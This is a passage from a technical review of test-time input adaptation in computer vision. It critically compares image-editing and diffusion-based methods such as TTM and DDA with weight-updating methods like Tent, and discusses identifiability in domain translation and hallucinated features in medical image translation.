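Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, try to avoid that guess. Their method, TTM, uses an off-the-shelf editor and trains nothing. Given an input image $x$ and a text $r$ describing the source domain, the editor $G$ produces the adapted image $G(x,r)$, and the task model $f$ computes $f(G(x,r))$.

They contrast this with a common use of generative models, producing extra training data. To prepare a street-scene model for fog, snow and night, one can have a generator redraw the training images in those conditions and then train on the results. This requires a prompt for every target domain that might matter, but there may be no limit to the number of such domains, and a short text may describe each one poorly. The source domain is a single domain that the model's maker already knows, so redrawing the test images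 to match it requires only one prompt.

The argument is sound for the prompt, but the method still needs information about the targets. An editor can remove fog only if it has learned what fog looks like and what tends to lie behind it. TTM relies on the editor for this, which is reasonable for weather but less so for shifts that are rare in web images, such as the look of a particular microscope. The prompt for driving scenes also includes some information about the targets, because it tells the editor to remove adverse weather as well as to produce a sunny day. Jadon and colleagues say that naming the expected problems takes little prior knowledge, and that a language model could infer them from the test images.

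A short text also describes the source imprecisely. "Sunny" covers only a small part of what Cityscapes images have in common. TTM's output belongs to the editor's own synthetic domain, and unlike SDA, TTM does not prepare the task model for that domain.

### Writing the prompt

A language model writes the prompt. Jadon and colleagues first write a longer text, which they call a meta-prompt, containing:

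- the task, such as segmentation, and the aim of improving it on test images
- the editor in use, with advice from its documentation
- the setting, such as road scenes, and the shifts to expect
- the requirement to change the appearance while keeping the layout

They give this to GPT-5, a language model that also accepts images, and can include a few source images. GPT-5 returns one prompt, which they use for every test image. For driving scenes, the prompt specifies bright, dry weather and even lighting, with object positions, scale, camera angle and framing unchanged.

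How well the editor cleared snow from a street scene depended on the prompt. The short handwritten instruction "remove snow from the image" often failed. A prompt that GPT-5 wrote from a looser request came closer, but the editor also erased a car from the road. With the full meta-prompt, the editor removed the snow and kept the car. Erasing the car is more worrying than leaving the snow, because a segmentation model would then correctly label the edited image as empty road, though the real street has a car on it. The wording of TTM's meta-prompt makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

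As a safeguard, TTM averages the class probabilities at each pixel over the original and edited images, but only for segmentation. Averaging for detection would first require matching the boxes found in the two images. Jadon and colleagues consider averaging unnecessary for classification because a class label doesn't depend on exact positions. That reason is not fully convincing, since an editor can change what an object is as well as where it is, and averaging helped DDA in classification.

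### Results on driving scenes

The segmentation tests use five networks trained on Cityscapes, ranging from DeepLabV3+, an older convolutional network, to Mask2Former, a large transformer. The two main editors are Flux.1 Kontext Max, a commercial model, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, whose weights are public. The target datasets include ACDC, Dark Zurich, BDD100K (American driving scenes) and a night-time subset of BDD100K. The table gives the mIoU averaged over the five networks.

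| Target | No adaptation | TTM with Flux | TTM with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 50.4 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Dark Zurich | 28.6 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| BDD100K-Night | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K | 51.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |

The gains at night are very large, especially for weaker networks. With Qwen, DeepLabV3+ rose from 19.8 to 44.8 on Dark Zurich, while Mask2Former rose from 40.6 to 51.3. On ACDC, DeepLabV3+ reached 58.3 with TTM, above the 57.1 that a much stronger transformer scored without it.

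Dark Zurich's validation set has only 50 images, and an editor produces a different picture for each random seed. Jadon and colleagues therefore repeated the Qwen edits with ten seeds. The standard deviation for each network was between 1.2 and 1.6 points, compared with gains of 10 to 24 points, so variation between seeds does not explain the improvement. The average over networks and seeds was 45.5, slightly below the 46.3 in the table. The two editors differ by 1.3 points on this dataset, which is about as large as the variation between seeds and is therefore weak evidence of which is better. The standard deviations do not include the uncertainty from testing on just 50 scenes.

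Qwen brought no average gain on the full BDD100K dataset. It helped the three weaker networks by 0.8 to 1.9 points and hurt the two stronger ones, with Mask2Former falling from 58.0 to 55.0. Jadon and colleagues suggest that Flux handles a change of geography better, which is the main difference between BDD100K and Cityscapes. But the prompt instructs the editor to keep the scene as it is, so neither editor should be turning an American street into a German one. A simpler explanation is that the full dataset has less bad weather and darkness to remove, so the benefit of removing them doesn't outweigh the damage from redrawing. Running TTM on Cityscapes' own validation images, which have no shift, would measure that damage.

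The results without averaging support the simpler explanation. They cover Mask2Former with Flux:

| Target | Original image only | Edited image only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 60.5 | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| Dark Zurich | 40.6 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| BDD100K-Night | 40.6 | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| BDD100K | 58.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

At night, predictions on the edited image are clearly better than those on the original. On ACDC, they are no better, and the whole gain of 3.8 points comes from averaging the two. The same happened with DDA and the ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet-C. On BDD100K, predictions on the edited image are 2.3 points worse. Part of the benefit of averaging may be unrelated to the source domain, since averaging predictions over mirrored or rescaled copies of an image often improves segmentation too. Averaging the original with such a copy would be a useful baseline.

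In detection, the model receives only the edited image, so the original can't correct editing mistakes as it can in segmentation. On 501 night-time images from BDD100K, editing with Flux raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, from 13.4 to 28.4, and that of the related Mask R-CNN from 10.2 to 31.8. Editing with Qwen raised them to only 18.4 and 19.0, although Qwen had been slightly ahead of Flux in segmenting night scenes. Qwen may have done worse in detection because it moves, removes or reshapes objects more often, but the averaged segmentation scores for the two editors aren't enough to confirm this.

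### The choice of editor

Jadon and colleagues compared more editors on BDD100K-Night, using the same prompt and Mask2Former, which scores 40.6 without adaptation. The score rose to 42.3 with Flux.1 Kontext Dev (the public version of the commercial Flux model), 43.5 with Google's Nano-Banana, 45.3 with SeedEdit 3.0, 47.1 with Qwen, 48.7 with FLUX.2 Dev and 49.1 with Flux.1 Kontext Max. All of these editors can turn night into day convincingly. Jadon and colleagues attribute Kontext Max's lead to how well it preserves the content of the scene.

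The comparison may favour some editors, because all six used the same prompt even though the meta-prompt is meant to fit one editor. Kontext Dev, run with only eight denoising steps, lowered Mask2Former's scores to 40.1 on BDD100K-Night and from 60.5 to 57.0 on ACDC. A general editor can therefore make a system perform worse than it would with no adaptation, even with averaging.

Small editors did no worse than large ones. Four versions of FLUX.2 Klein, with four or nine billion parameters, scored 49.9 to 50.9 at night, all above Kontext Max, and 64.0 to 67.7 on ACDC. They take seconds or less per image on current processors. These results don't suggest that the mapping requires the largest available model, but a user without labels would have no direct way to tell whether an editor performs like Klein or like Kontext Dev before relying on it.

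### Which model recognises the object?

TTM's classification test uses renditions from ImageNet-R. Editing the images with a compressed version of Qwen raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 60.8%, and a ResNet-152's from 41.3% to 63.5%. The best alternative in the paper, a ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of heavy augmentation, reached 46.8%.

The alternatives in that comparison are all changes to the classifier or its training. Jadon and colleagues do not compare TTM with test-time adaptation methods such as DDA, GDA or Tent. Judging by results from different papers, TTM appears far ahead of GDA, which raised a ResNet-50 from a similar starting point of 37.0% to 44.5%. But TTM's editor was trained on far more than ImageNet, which makes the result hard to interpret.

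Suppose the test image is a few pencil lines that suggest a strawberry, and the editor returns a glossy red strawberry. The lines contain no colour or seed texture, so the editor must have recognised the strawberry in some form to add them. The ResNet then labels a picture that almost any classifier could label. In the extreme case, an editor would recognise the object and draw a stock photograph of it, and the ResNet would only convert that photograph into a label.

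In that case, the final accuracy would be the share of renditions that the editor draws as the right object, multiplied by the ResNet's accuracy on photographs. A ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes. To reach 60.8%, the editor would have to draw the right object about two thirds of the time, or more often if its pictures are harder to classify than real ones. That is quite plausible for a model trained on web images. In the tests by Tsai and colleagues, CLIP labelled 72.7% of the renditions correctly with no editing. Anyone with such a model may do better to use it to classify the renditions directly.

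Jadon and colleagues would probably not object to part of this account, since they credit the gains to the editor's "world knowledge". They also argue that editing can reduce uncertainty in the image itself. But an editor that supplies the answer is not doing domain adaptation in the usual sense, which means restoring the conditions under which the classifier can classify the image correctly.

Research from 2026 shows that editors do have internal knowledge of what is where. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation*, examined two editors, one of them a FLUX.2 Klein. They instructed each editor to remove a named object and compared the network's features at locations on the object (fg) with those in the background (bg), using

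$$\mathcal J=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{fg}}-\mu_{\mathrm{bg}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{fg}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{bg}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the features in each region. A high value means that the two regions are easy to separate. It was already high at the first denoising step, before any visible change, and stayed fairly stable afterwards. He and colleagues could then outline the object from that single step, without finishing the edit, and did so more accurately than earlier methods that needed no training for the task.

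This shows that the editor locates an object early when the instruction names it. An instruction to turn a drawing into a photograph may not name the object, and recognizing that some lines depict a strawberry is harder than finding a strawberry that the instruction mentions.

For driving scenes, the evidence points the other way. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, had a later version of Qwen-Image-Edit segment Cityscapes images by painting roads red, cars white and so on. Each prompt listed the classes present in the image, yet the editor scored only 25.7 mIoU over the 19 classes, and 49.5 after the researchers merged these into seven categories. Mask2Former had no such list and harder images, but it scored 51.3 on Dark Zurich when TTM averaged its predictions on the originals and on Qwen's edits, and 48.7 on Flux's edits alone.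 So although the editor may well have identified a dark shape as a car, the exact outlines and most of the distinctions between classes must have come from the segmentation network.

The score of 25.7 probably underestimates how well the editor can identify what is in an image. Liu and colleagues note that the score also depends on whether the editor follows the requested format, and a road painted in a colour closer to that of another class counts as an error. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Google's Nano Banana Pro given light additional training to output segmentations and depth maps as pictures. It matched or beat specialist models, including Segment Anything 3 for segmentation, which suggests that a generator may be capable of much more than its output shows without such training. If the result holds up, a generator of this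 kind could replace the task model instead of preparing images for it.

TTM's results don't settle whether the editor does most of the recognising. With TTM, the gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 on renditions shrank from 5.2 to 2.7 points, and the gap between DeepLabV3+ and Mask2Former on Dark Zurich shrank from 20.8 to 6.5. We should expect this if the editor does most of the recognising, because the choice of task model then matters less, but we should expect it equally if the editor only makes the images more ordinary, because weak models lose the most on unusual ones.

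A better control would use a few dozen newly designed shapes, which can't have appeared in the editor's training data. One could render them both as realistic photographs and as drawings, train a ResNet on the photographs, and test it on the drawings with and without TTM. The editor could use only what the drawing shows about each object. If TTM raised accuracy about as much as it does for strawberries and dogs, the editor would be changing the appearance and the ResNet would be recognising the objects. If the gain vanished, TTM's success on renditions would depend on the editor having already been trained on images of the objects.

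A simpler test needs only the existing data. Many current editors use a language model that also receives the image, and that model can label the renditions directly from the same list of 200 classes. Comparing its overall accuracy with TTM's would show whether generating a photograph first is worthwhile. Comparing the results image by image would be more informative. TTM might correct the ResNet's initial errors only on drawings that the language model can name. If it also corrected many that the language model can't name, the editor would be helping the ResNet detect something that the language model had missed.

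## What must be true of the shift, and what happens when it is not?

Redrawing a test image helps the task model only under certain conditions. These conditions are much the same whether the generator is a diffusion model trained on the source domain or a general image editor. A user without labels usually can't confirm that they hold.

### Five assumptions

1. The label depends only on content that the two domains share. TTM's prompt for driving scenes asks for dry weather. That suits a network that outlines roads and cars, but a network that looks for ice would then find none.
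2. The noise level that merges the two domains is lower than the level that merges the classes. Otherwise any noise strong enough to hide the shift also hides the label, as with the input (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example.
3. The test image still contains the evidence for the label. If a pedestrian at night is as black as the background in every pixel, no generator can find out that someone is there.
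4. The classes are about as common in the target domain as in the source domain. A generator trained mostly on healthy scans will tend to turn a doubtful shadow into healthy tissue, which is often wrong in a clinic where most patients are ill.
5. The object belongs to a class that the task model knows. A kangaroo on the road has no correct label for a model trained on German streets, and a generator may redraw it as a pedestrian.

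To state the condition about shared content exactly, split an image into content $c$, which the mapping keeps, and appearance $s$, which it replaces. The assumption is

$$p(y\mid c,s)=p(y\mid c),$$

so the appearance adds no information about the label once the content is known. What counts as content therefore depends on the task. In the CdSprites-5 test, DSI helped a shape classifier by recolouring each shape to match the training images. If the task had been to name the colour, the same adapted images would have made roughly half the answers wrong, because colour and shape are unrelated in the test images.

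On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues needed noise about as strong to merge corrupted and undamaged images as the noise at which Sclocchi and colleagues saw class scores change abruptly. Noise strong enough to hide the corruption may therefore also change the image's class. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why DDA needs guidance.

DSI gained 1.68 points on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, and 1.38 on sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, more than it gained on Office-Home, which has 65. These results don't fit Yu and colleagues' view that labels are harder to preserve when there are more classes. The classifiers started at about 36% and 19% accuracy on the two larger sets, compared with 66% on Office-Home, so they had more errors to correct. The similarity between classes probably matters more than their number.

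### Why matching the source distribution is not enough

A generator that swaps two equally common classes, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, matches the source distribution perfectly but gets every label wrong. If one class is more common, a full swap no longer matches the source distribution, but a partial swap still can. With 70% cats and 30% dogs, the generator could turn all the dogs into cats and three sevenths of the cats into dogs. The output would still be 70% cats and 30% dogs, but only 40% of the images would keep their class.

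Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, analyse this problem for translators between two domains, such as CycleGAN. Let $g$ be the correct map from the target domain to the source domain, and let $h$ be a function that rearranges source images without changing their distribution, known as a measure-preserving automorphism. Then $h(g(x))$ matches the source distribution just as well as $g(x)$ does. For a normally distributed quantity with mean $\mu$, one such function is the reflection

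$$h(x)=2\mu-x .$$

If the mean is 10, an input whose correct source-domain value is 12 comes out as 8, and no test of the output distribution can detect the error.

Shrestha and Fu prove that some function of this kind, other than the one that changes nothing, exists whenever the source images have a continuous density that is positive throughout a simply connected region (roughly, one piece without holes). They credit Moriakov and colleagues (2020) with similar results under more assumptions. The correct map is therefore not unique, but the proof doesn't show how much harm the other maps do, because $h$ may only exchange images of the same class. But in Shrestha and Fu's examples from CycleGAN and two similar translators, where the task was to turn upright handwritten digits into rotated ones, some digits came out as different digits.

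CycleGAN is meant to preserve content by training a second translator in the opposite direction and penalising any difference between an image and its round trip. But the first translator can change the content without penalty if the second one reverses the change. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a handbag-to-shoe translator that swaps stripes and checks. The shoes still include both patterns, and the return trip restores the original handbag. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) also concludes that matched distributions and an invertible map do not guarantee that an individual image keeps its meaning.

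### What makes the map unique again

Identifying the correct map requires more information than the two distributions provide. Shrestha and Fu divide the images into subgroups by an attribute that translation should not change, such as hair colour, and require the map to match every subgroup separately. Suppose two subgroups have normally distributed values with the same spread and means of 10 and 14. Reflection about 10 preserves the first distribution but moves the mean of the second from 14 to 6, so no single reflection works for both. If the subgroups differ enough, only the correct map meets the requirement. The subgroups must also overlap, because otherwise a map could scramble each one separately. An existing model such as CLIP can supply the attributes if nobody has recorded them.

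Galanti and colleagues instead hypothesize that, among the maps that match the distributions, the simplest one, meaning the one that needs the fewest network layers, is close to the correct one. They illustrate this with two parallel line segments, each covered evenly with points. Infinitely many maps carry one segment to the other, but a network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent only the map that keeps the order of the points and the map that reverses it. Galanti and colleagues accept both as meaningful, but if the label depends on which half of the segment a point lies in, the reversed map makes every label wrong. Their general theorem bounds the number of simplest maps by the number of fairly simple rearrangements that preserve the distribution. They expect that number to be small but do not prove it.

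Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, need only one correctly matched pair of images, plus an assumption about structure. For every input value, there must be a set of output values that have this input, and no other, as a common influence. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose the map with the fewest dependencies between input and output values. The only possible errors are then that it reorders the input values or transforms them one at a time.
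2. Require the output to match the desired distribution. This leaves a finite number of maps.
3. Check the remaining maps against the matched pair. With probability one, only the correct map passes.

In the reflection example, a pair that gives the correct value as 12 rules out the map that returns 8. Only a pair whose value is exactly the mean would fail to rule it out. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

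The structural assumption seems plausible for fog that lightens each pixel, but less so for turning a drawing into a photograph, where the right colour for one patch depends on the whole drawing. All three approaches also assume that the correct map is invertible, but blur and darkness can make different scenes look the same. They all learn from a collection of images from each domain, while test-time adaptation usually starts with no images from the target domain.

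Diffusion-based input adaptation doesn't learn its map by matching two collections of images, so nothing in its training favours swapping classes. Limited noise and guidance select a map by keeping the result close to the test image. This extra condition works only if the correct source image is closer to the test image than source images of other classes are. It fails when the shift changes appearance a lot and the classes differ only slightly.

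### Tumours added and removed

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested what happens when class frequencies differ. They trained networks to turn one type of brain MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1). The T1 scans correspond to the source domain here, because the output should resemble them. The data were 1,700 slices from a synthetic MRI dataset, half of them with tumours. They built their training sets from 1,400 slices and kept 300 for testing, of which 53% had tumours.

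They compared three kinds of translator:

- CycleGAN learned from unpaired scans. Half of its Flair scans always had tumours, while the share among its T1 scans varied.
- A conditional GAN learned from matched Flair and T1 scans of the same slices. A second network judged whether each pair looked real.
- An L1 network learned from the same pairs by minimising the difference at each pixel, with no attempt to match distributions.

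Cohen and colleagues trained each of the three kinds of translator with 11 different shares of tumour scans, from 0% to 100%, which gave 33 models. For the two paired methods, the share was the same in the source and target images. A separate classifier with 80% accuracy then judged whether each translated test scan showed a tumour, and Cohen and colleagues measured the average pixel difference from the true T1 scan. If a translator preserved the content, the share of test scans judged to have tumours should not depend on the share of tumour scans in its training data.

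With CycleGAN, more of the translated scans showed tumours as the share of tumours among the T1 training scans rose. When those training scans were all healthy, CycleGAN removed tumours, and when they all showed tumours, it added tumours to healthy brains. The round-trip penalty did not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues point out that the translated image can contain hidden information for the return translation, so a tumour could disappear from view and still be restored on the way back.

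The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but its pixel error changed with the share of tumours, and the tumours in its images grew as that share increased. The L1 network was the most consistent. It failed mainly when its test scans contained tumours but its training scans did not. After training only on scans with tumours, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because every tumour scan also includes healthy tissue.

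Cohen and colleagues call their main example a caricature, and a training set with no tumours is extreme. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the classifier used to detect tumours was wrong about a fifth of the time. But the same classifier was used on the same test scans throughout, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain why tumours became more common in CycleGAN's output with each change in the training data. The classifier may even have missed part of the effect, because in some cases its output was correct for all 33 models although the tumour visibly faded when the share of tumour images in the training data was low and grew when it was high.

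Cohen and colleagues advise against direct interpretation of translated scans, for example by doctors, but do not object to using them as extra training data. Input adaptation is closer to the use they warn against, because the task model bases its answer on the translated image.

A diffusion model is less exposed to this problem because it processes each image separately and has no overall share of tumours to match. Class frequencies still matter wherever the noise has hidden the evidence. Suppose 1% of source scans show a tumour, and a particular noised scan is ten times as likely to arise from a brain with a tumour as from one without. An ideal denoiser then draws a tumour with probability

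$$\frac{0.01\times10}{0.01\times10+0.99}\approx9\%.$$

In a clinic where half of the scans show tumours, the correct probability is 10/11, or 91%. A classifier trained on the same source data would share this bias, but if it reported 9%, someone who knew the local tumour frequency could correct the figure to 91%. After redrawing, 91% of such scans show a clearly healthy brain. The classifier then gives them a near-zero probability of a tumour, which no longer contains the information needed for that correction.

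### Does editing reduce the uncertainty in the image?

Jadon and colleagues claim more for TTM than higher accuracy. They divide the uncertainty about the label $y$ of an image $x$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[f_\theta(x)]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the task model's parameters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, so more training data can reduce it. More data can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, for example from darkness, snow or one object hiding another.

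According to Jadon and colleagues, a general editor has broad visual knowledge similar to a person's visual experience. When it turns a snowy or dark scene into a clear one, it therefore makes

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid G(x),\theta)<\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta).$$

They argue that generating extra training images could not achieve this, because the uncertainty is in the input, not the model. The intuition is reasonable, since a network trained only on clear weather may not infer, as a person would, that there is a road under a strip of snow between two rows of parked cars.

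However, the editor computes its output from the test image, a prompt and random noise. The prompt is the same for every image and the noise is unrelated to the scene, so neither contains information about what was in front of this particular camera. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$H(Y\mid G(X))\;\ge\;H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty about the true label that remains after seeing the image. Editing can't lower this average. What the editor contributes is knowledge of what scenes are usually like. That knowledge can make the prediction more accurate, but the uncertainty it removes existed because the task model had learned too little, so by Jadon and colleagues' own definitions it was epistemic.

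The task model can become more confident without any new evidence. For example, a dark shape by the road in a night photograph might have a 70% chance of being a pedestrian and a 30% chance of being a rubbish bin, given everything visible in the photograph. The editor draws one of them sharply in sunshine, and the task model labels it with 99% confidence. If the editor always draws the likelier object, the label is right 70% of the time. Logarithmic loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, would average 0.61 if the model assigned 70% confidence to its label, but 1.39 at 99%.

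TTM's gains in mIoU and top-1 accuracy can't settle the question, because neither measures how confident the model is in its correct and incorrect answers. A direct test would check whether predictions made with 99% confidence on edited images are right 99% of the time.

Averaging predictions over several edits can restore some of the lost uncertainty. If the editor draws a pedestrian in seven edits out of ten, the average prediction returns to about 70%. Decorruptor already averages over several edits, although Oh and colleagues introduced this to improve accuracy. Differences between the edits would also show which parts of the scene the editor had invented. But this works only if the editor's outputs vary as much as the evidence allows. If it drew a pedestrian every time, the prediction would look certain. Averaging with the original image, as TTM does for segmentation, also lowers the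 confidence, but not necessarily to the right level.

### Objects of an unknown class

When an object belongs to none of the task model's classes, no adapted image can lead to the right label, and the best response is to flag the image. Redrawing makes this harder because a generator trained on the source domain tends to produce familiar objects, so it may turn a strange object into one that the task model labels confidently. DSI's confidence rule would then accept the result. Cohen and colleagues warn of a related problem in medicine, where an image translator cannot properly transform a disease that was missing from its training data.

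The generator's limits might also help detect unfamiliar inputs. If it can generate only familiar things, it should reproduce a familiar image closely and an unfamiliar one badly. One can therefore flag an image $x$ when its distance from its reconstruction, $d(x,G(x))$, exceeds a threshold set on source images. Graham and colleagues (2023) use diffusion models for this kind of detection. Yu and colleagues note that measures developed for it could replace confidence in DSI, but leave the idea to future work.

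In input adaptation, however, a large distance can also mean that the method is working. A photograph of a car in thick fog should change a lot, because the method is meant to remove the fog. In the two-coordinate example at $\tau=1$, an ideal denoiser moves the input (−2, 3), which it usually repairs, by about 3 units, but it moves an object of an unknown third class at (0, 0) by less than 2. Any threshold low enough to reject the unknown object would also reject (−2, 3).

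A more useful alarm would compare only the content, using features that hardly respond to weather or style. It could also compare each image's distance with those of other recent images, so that fog common to all of them would not trigger it, but the system would then no longer treat each input independently. Guidance also makes strange objects harder to detect, because it pulls the result toward the test image and so reduces the distance for them too. With a general editor, the alarm may fail altogether. An editor trained on web images can probably draw a kangaroo well, so the distance would be small even though the task model has no kangaroo class.

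### Source bias and inspection

A generator can also change familiar objects to match what is common in the source domain. Gao and colleagues warn that DDA's diffusion model may reflect or amplify biases in its training data, and that adaptation may remove important or sensitive attributes of the test images. For example, if nearly all the doctors in the source photographs were men, the model could turn a blurred photograph of a woman in a white coat into one of a man. The label "doctor" would still be correct, so accuracy would not reveal the change.

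Gao and colleagues reply that people can at least inspect and monitor the adapted images, though making good use of this takes diligence and more research into automated analysis.

Inspection should catch large errors, such as the car that disappeared from the snowy road, if the inspector also sees the original, because an empty road looks normal on its own. Smaller changes are easier to miss, and Cohen and colleagues added arrows to their figures to point out tumours that CycleGAN had introduced. Nobody can compare every frame from a moving car, so a check would have to be automatic. To catch a missing car, the check would have to detect the car in the original image, which is the task the adaptation was supposed to make easier.

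## Is it better than updating the model's weights, and what does it cost?

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic comparison when they introduced DDA, testing it against MEMO, Tent and re-estimated batch normalisation at the most severe level of ImageNet-C. They also varied whether the test images arrived singly or in batches, shuffled or sorted by class, and with one kind of damage at a time or all 15 mixed together. These conditions don't affect DDA, because it treats each image independently. Tent's accuracy ranged from the best in the comparison to no better than guessing, depending on these conditions.

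### One image at a time

MEMO is the closest match for DDA, since both are episodic. With a ResNet-50, MEMO scored 24.7% and DDA 29.7%, and DDA led by 3.6 to 10.5 points across the five classifiers. For three of them, MEMO was worse than no adaptation, lowering Swin-T from 33.1% to 29.5%, for example.

MEMO updates the model so that its predictions on altered copies of an image agree. Copies of a noisy photograph are still noisy, so if the noise pushes most of them toward the same wrong class, the update strengthens the error. DDA removes some of the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

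### Why Tent depends on the stream

To test Tent, Gao and colleagues joined all 15 corruptions into one stream and never reset the weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method and order of the images | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| DDA, any order | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Tent, single images, shuffled classes | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
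| Tent, batches of 64, sorted by class | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Tent, batches of 64, shuffled classes | 7.6 | 43.3 | 48.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64, shuffled classes and mixed corruptions | 3.9 | 44.1 | 51.9 |

Tent beats DDA by 3 to 8 points on the two newer networks when batches are large and shuffled, but its accuracy collapses with single images or sorted classes. Swin-T falls to about 0.1%, the score a classifier would get on 1,000 equally common classes by giving every image the same label.

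On a single image, Tent can lower the entropy just by favouring the class the model already ranks highest. Batches sorted by class have almost the same problem. Each class has 50 images per corruption, so when the corruptions also arrive one after another, a batch of 64 contains at most three classes. Tent makes the model more confident in those classes, then does the same for the next few. In a shuffled batch, most images belong to different classes, so the updates toward particular classes partly cancel, and what remains mostly corrects for the damage that the images share.

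The ResNet-50 fails even on shuffled batches, probably for two reasons. First, it uses batch normalisation, so the other images in the batch affect how the network rescales each one. Swin and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, and mixing the corruptions doesn't hurt them. Second, errors accumulate over the joint stream of 750,000 images, which takes more than 11,000 updates without a reset.

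Re-estimated batch normalisation has the first problem but not the second, because it takes no gradient steps. On mixed corruptions it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 10.3%. Suppose half the images in a batch are only mildly damaged, and one feature still has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the network needs. In the other half, heavier damage has moved the mean to 4 but left the standard deviation at 1. The pooled mean is 2 and the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+4}\approx2.2$. Rescaling then gives the mildly damaged images a mean of about −0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, although they needed no correction.

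### The same method on an easier stream

A second set of results shows how much this depends on the stream. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) restored the original weights before each new corruption. Their ResNet-50 scored 18.0% without adaptation, close to Gao and colleagues' figure, and 42.7% with Tent, compared with 7.6% for Tent on the joint stream.

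On this easier stream, even re-estimated batch normalisation beats DDA, by 33.3% to 29.7%, and it runs about as fast as the unadapted network. But a system in use needs a signal for when to reset. That signal might be available in a factory where someone has just changed a lens, but a car gets no label when rain turns to fog.

The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of damage. The next table combines three sources. The results for the unadapted network and the weight-updating methods come from Alfarra and colleagues, those for DDA from Yu, Oh and colleagues, and those for Decorruptor from Oh and colleagues. All three used a ResNet-50, and their unadapted accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. EATA is a version of Tent that learns only from reliable, non-redundant images and penalizes forgetting. Figures are percent accuracy, averaged within each group.

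| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.3 | 16.3 | 30.9 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Re-estimated batch normalisation | 15.9 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 33.3 |
| Tent | 29.7 | 36.4 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| EATA | 36.2 | 41.7 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| DDA | 50.5 | 14.8 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Decorruptor, eight edits | 45.2 | 16.7 | 45.7 | 31.9 | 34.2 |

On noise, DDA is about 14 points ahead of the best weight-updating method here, though its figure comes from a small sample. It is far behind on everything else, most clearly on fog, where Tent scores 57.3% and DDA scores 18.6%.

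The two approaches correct different kinds of corruption. Fog and low contrast weaken a feature's responses by roughly the same amount everywhere. Re-estimating the feature's mean and standard deviation largely undoes this, but DDA's low-pass filter puts the fog back into the image. Pixel noise disrupts fine patterns differently at every point, so no single shift or rescaling of a feature can restore them, but a diffusion model learns to remove this kind of noise.

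### Does the early advantage still hold?

On ordinary shuffled streams, later results favour updating the weights, contrary to the conclusion by Gao and colleagues in *Back to the Source* that input adaptation is more robust. Among the input-only methods described so far, the best result with a ResNet-50 is Decorruptor's 34.2%. For methods that update weights, Oh and colleagues list 43.0% for Tent and 48.6% for the newer DeYO. They don't name the classifier in that table, but it is probably a ResNet-50, because their Tent result nearly matches the 42.7% that Alfarra and colleagues got with one. If so, the best weight-updating method leads the best input-only method by about 14 points.

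A long stream without resets doesn't always ruin weight updating either. *Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, one after another. The error rate was 43.5% with no adaptation, 33.0% with DDA, 20.3% with Tent and 16.2% with CoTTA, which learns from the labels of a slowly changing copy of the model. DDA may be at a disadvantage here because the paper appears to use only its adapted images, without averaging, but averaging would hardly close a gap of 13 to 17 points. The conditions were much easier for Tent than batches of 64 images from 1,000 classes, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and each batch of 200 images had about 20 per class.

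The same experiment also suggests that Tent's errors build up over time. When the damage rose and fell gradually, which made the stream longer, CoTTA's error fell from 16.2% to 14.0%, while Tent's rose from 20.3% to 24.6%.

Decorruptor's results on video are similar. On UCF101-C, a set of damaged clips of human actions, Oh and colleagues raised accuracy from 51.4% to 64.3% by editing the frames and leaving the recognition network frozen. Re-estimated batch normalisation reached 65.8%, Tent 72.9%, and ViTTA, a weight-updating method designed for video, 78.3%.

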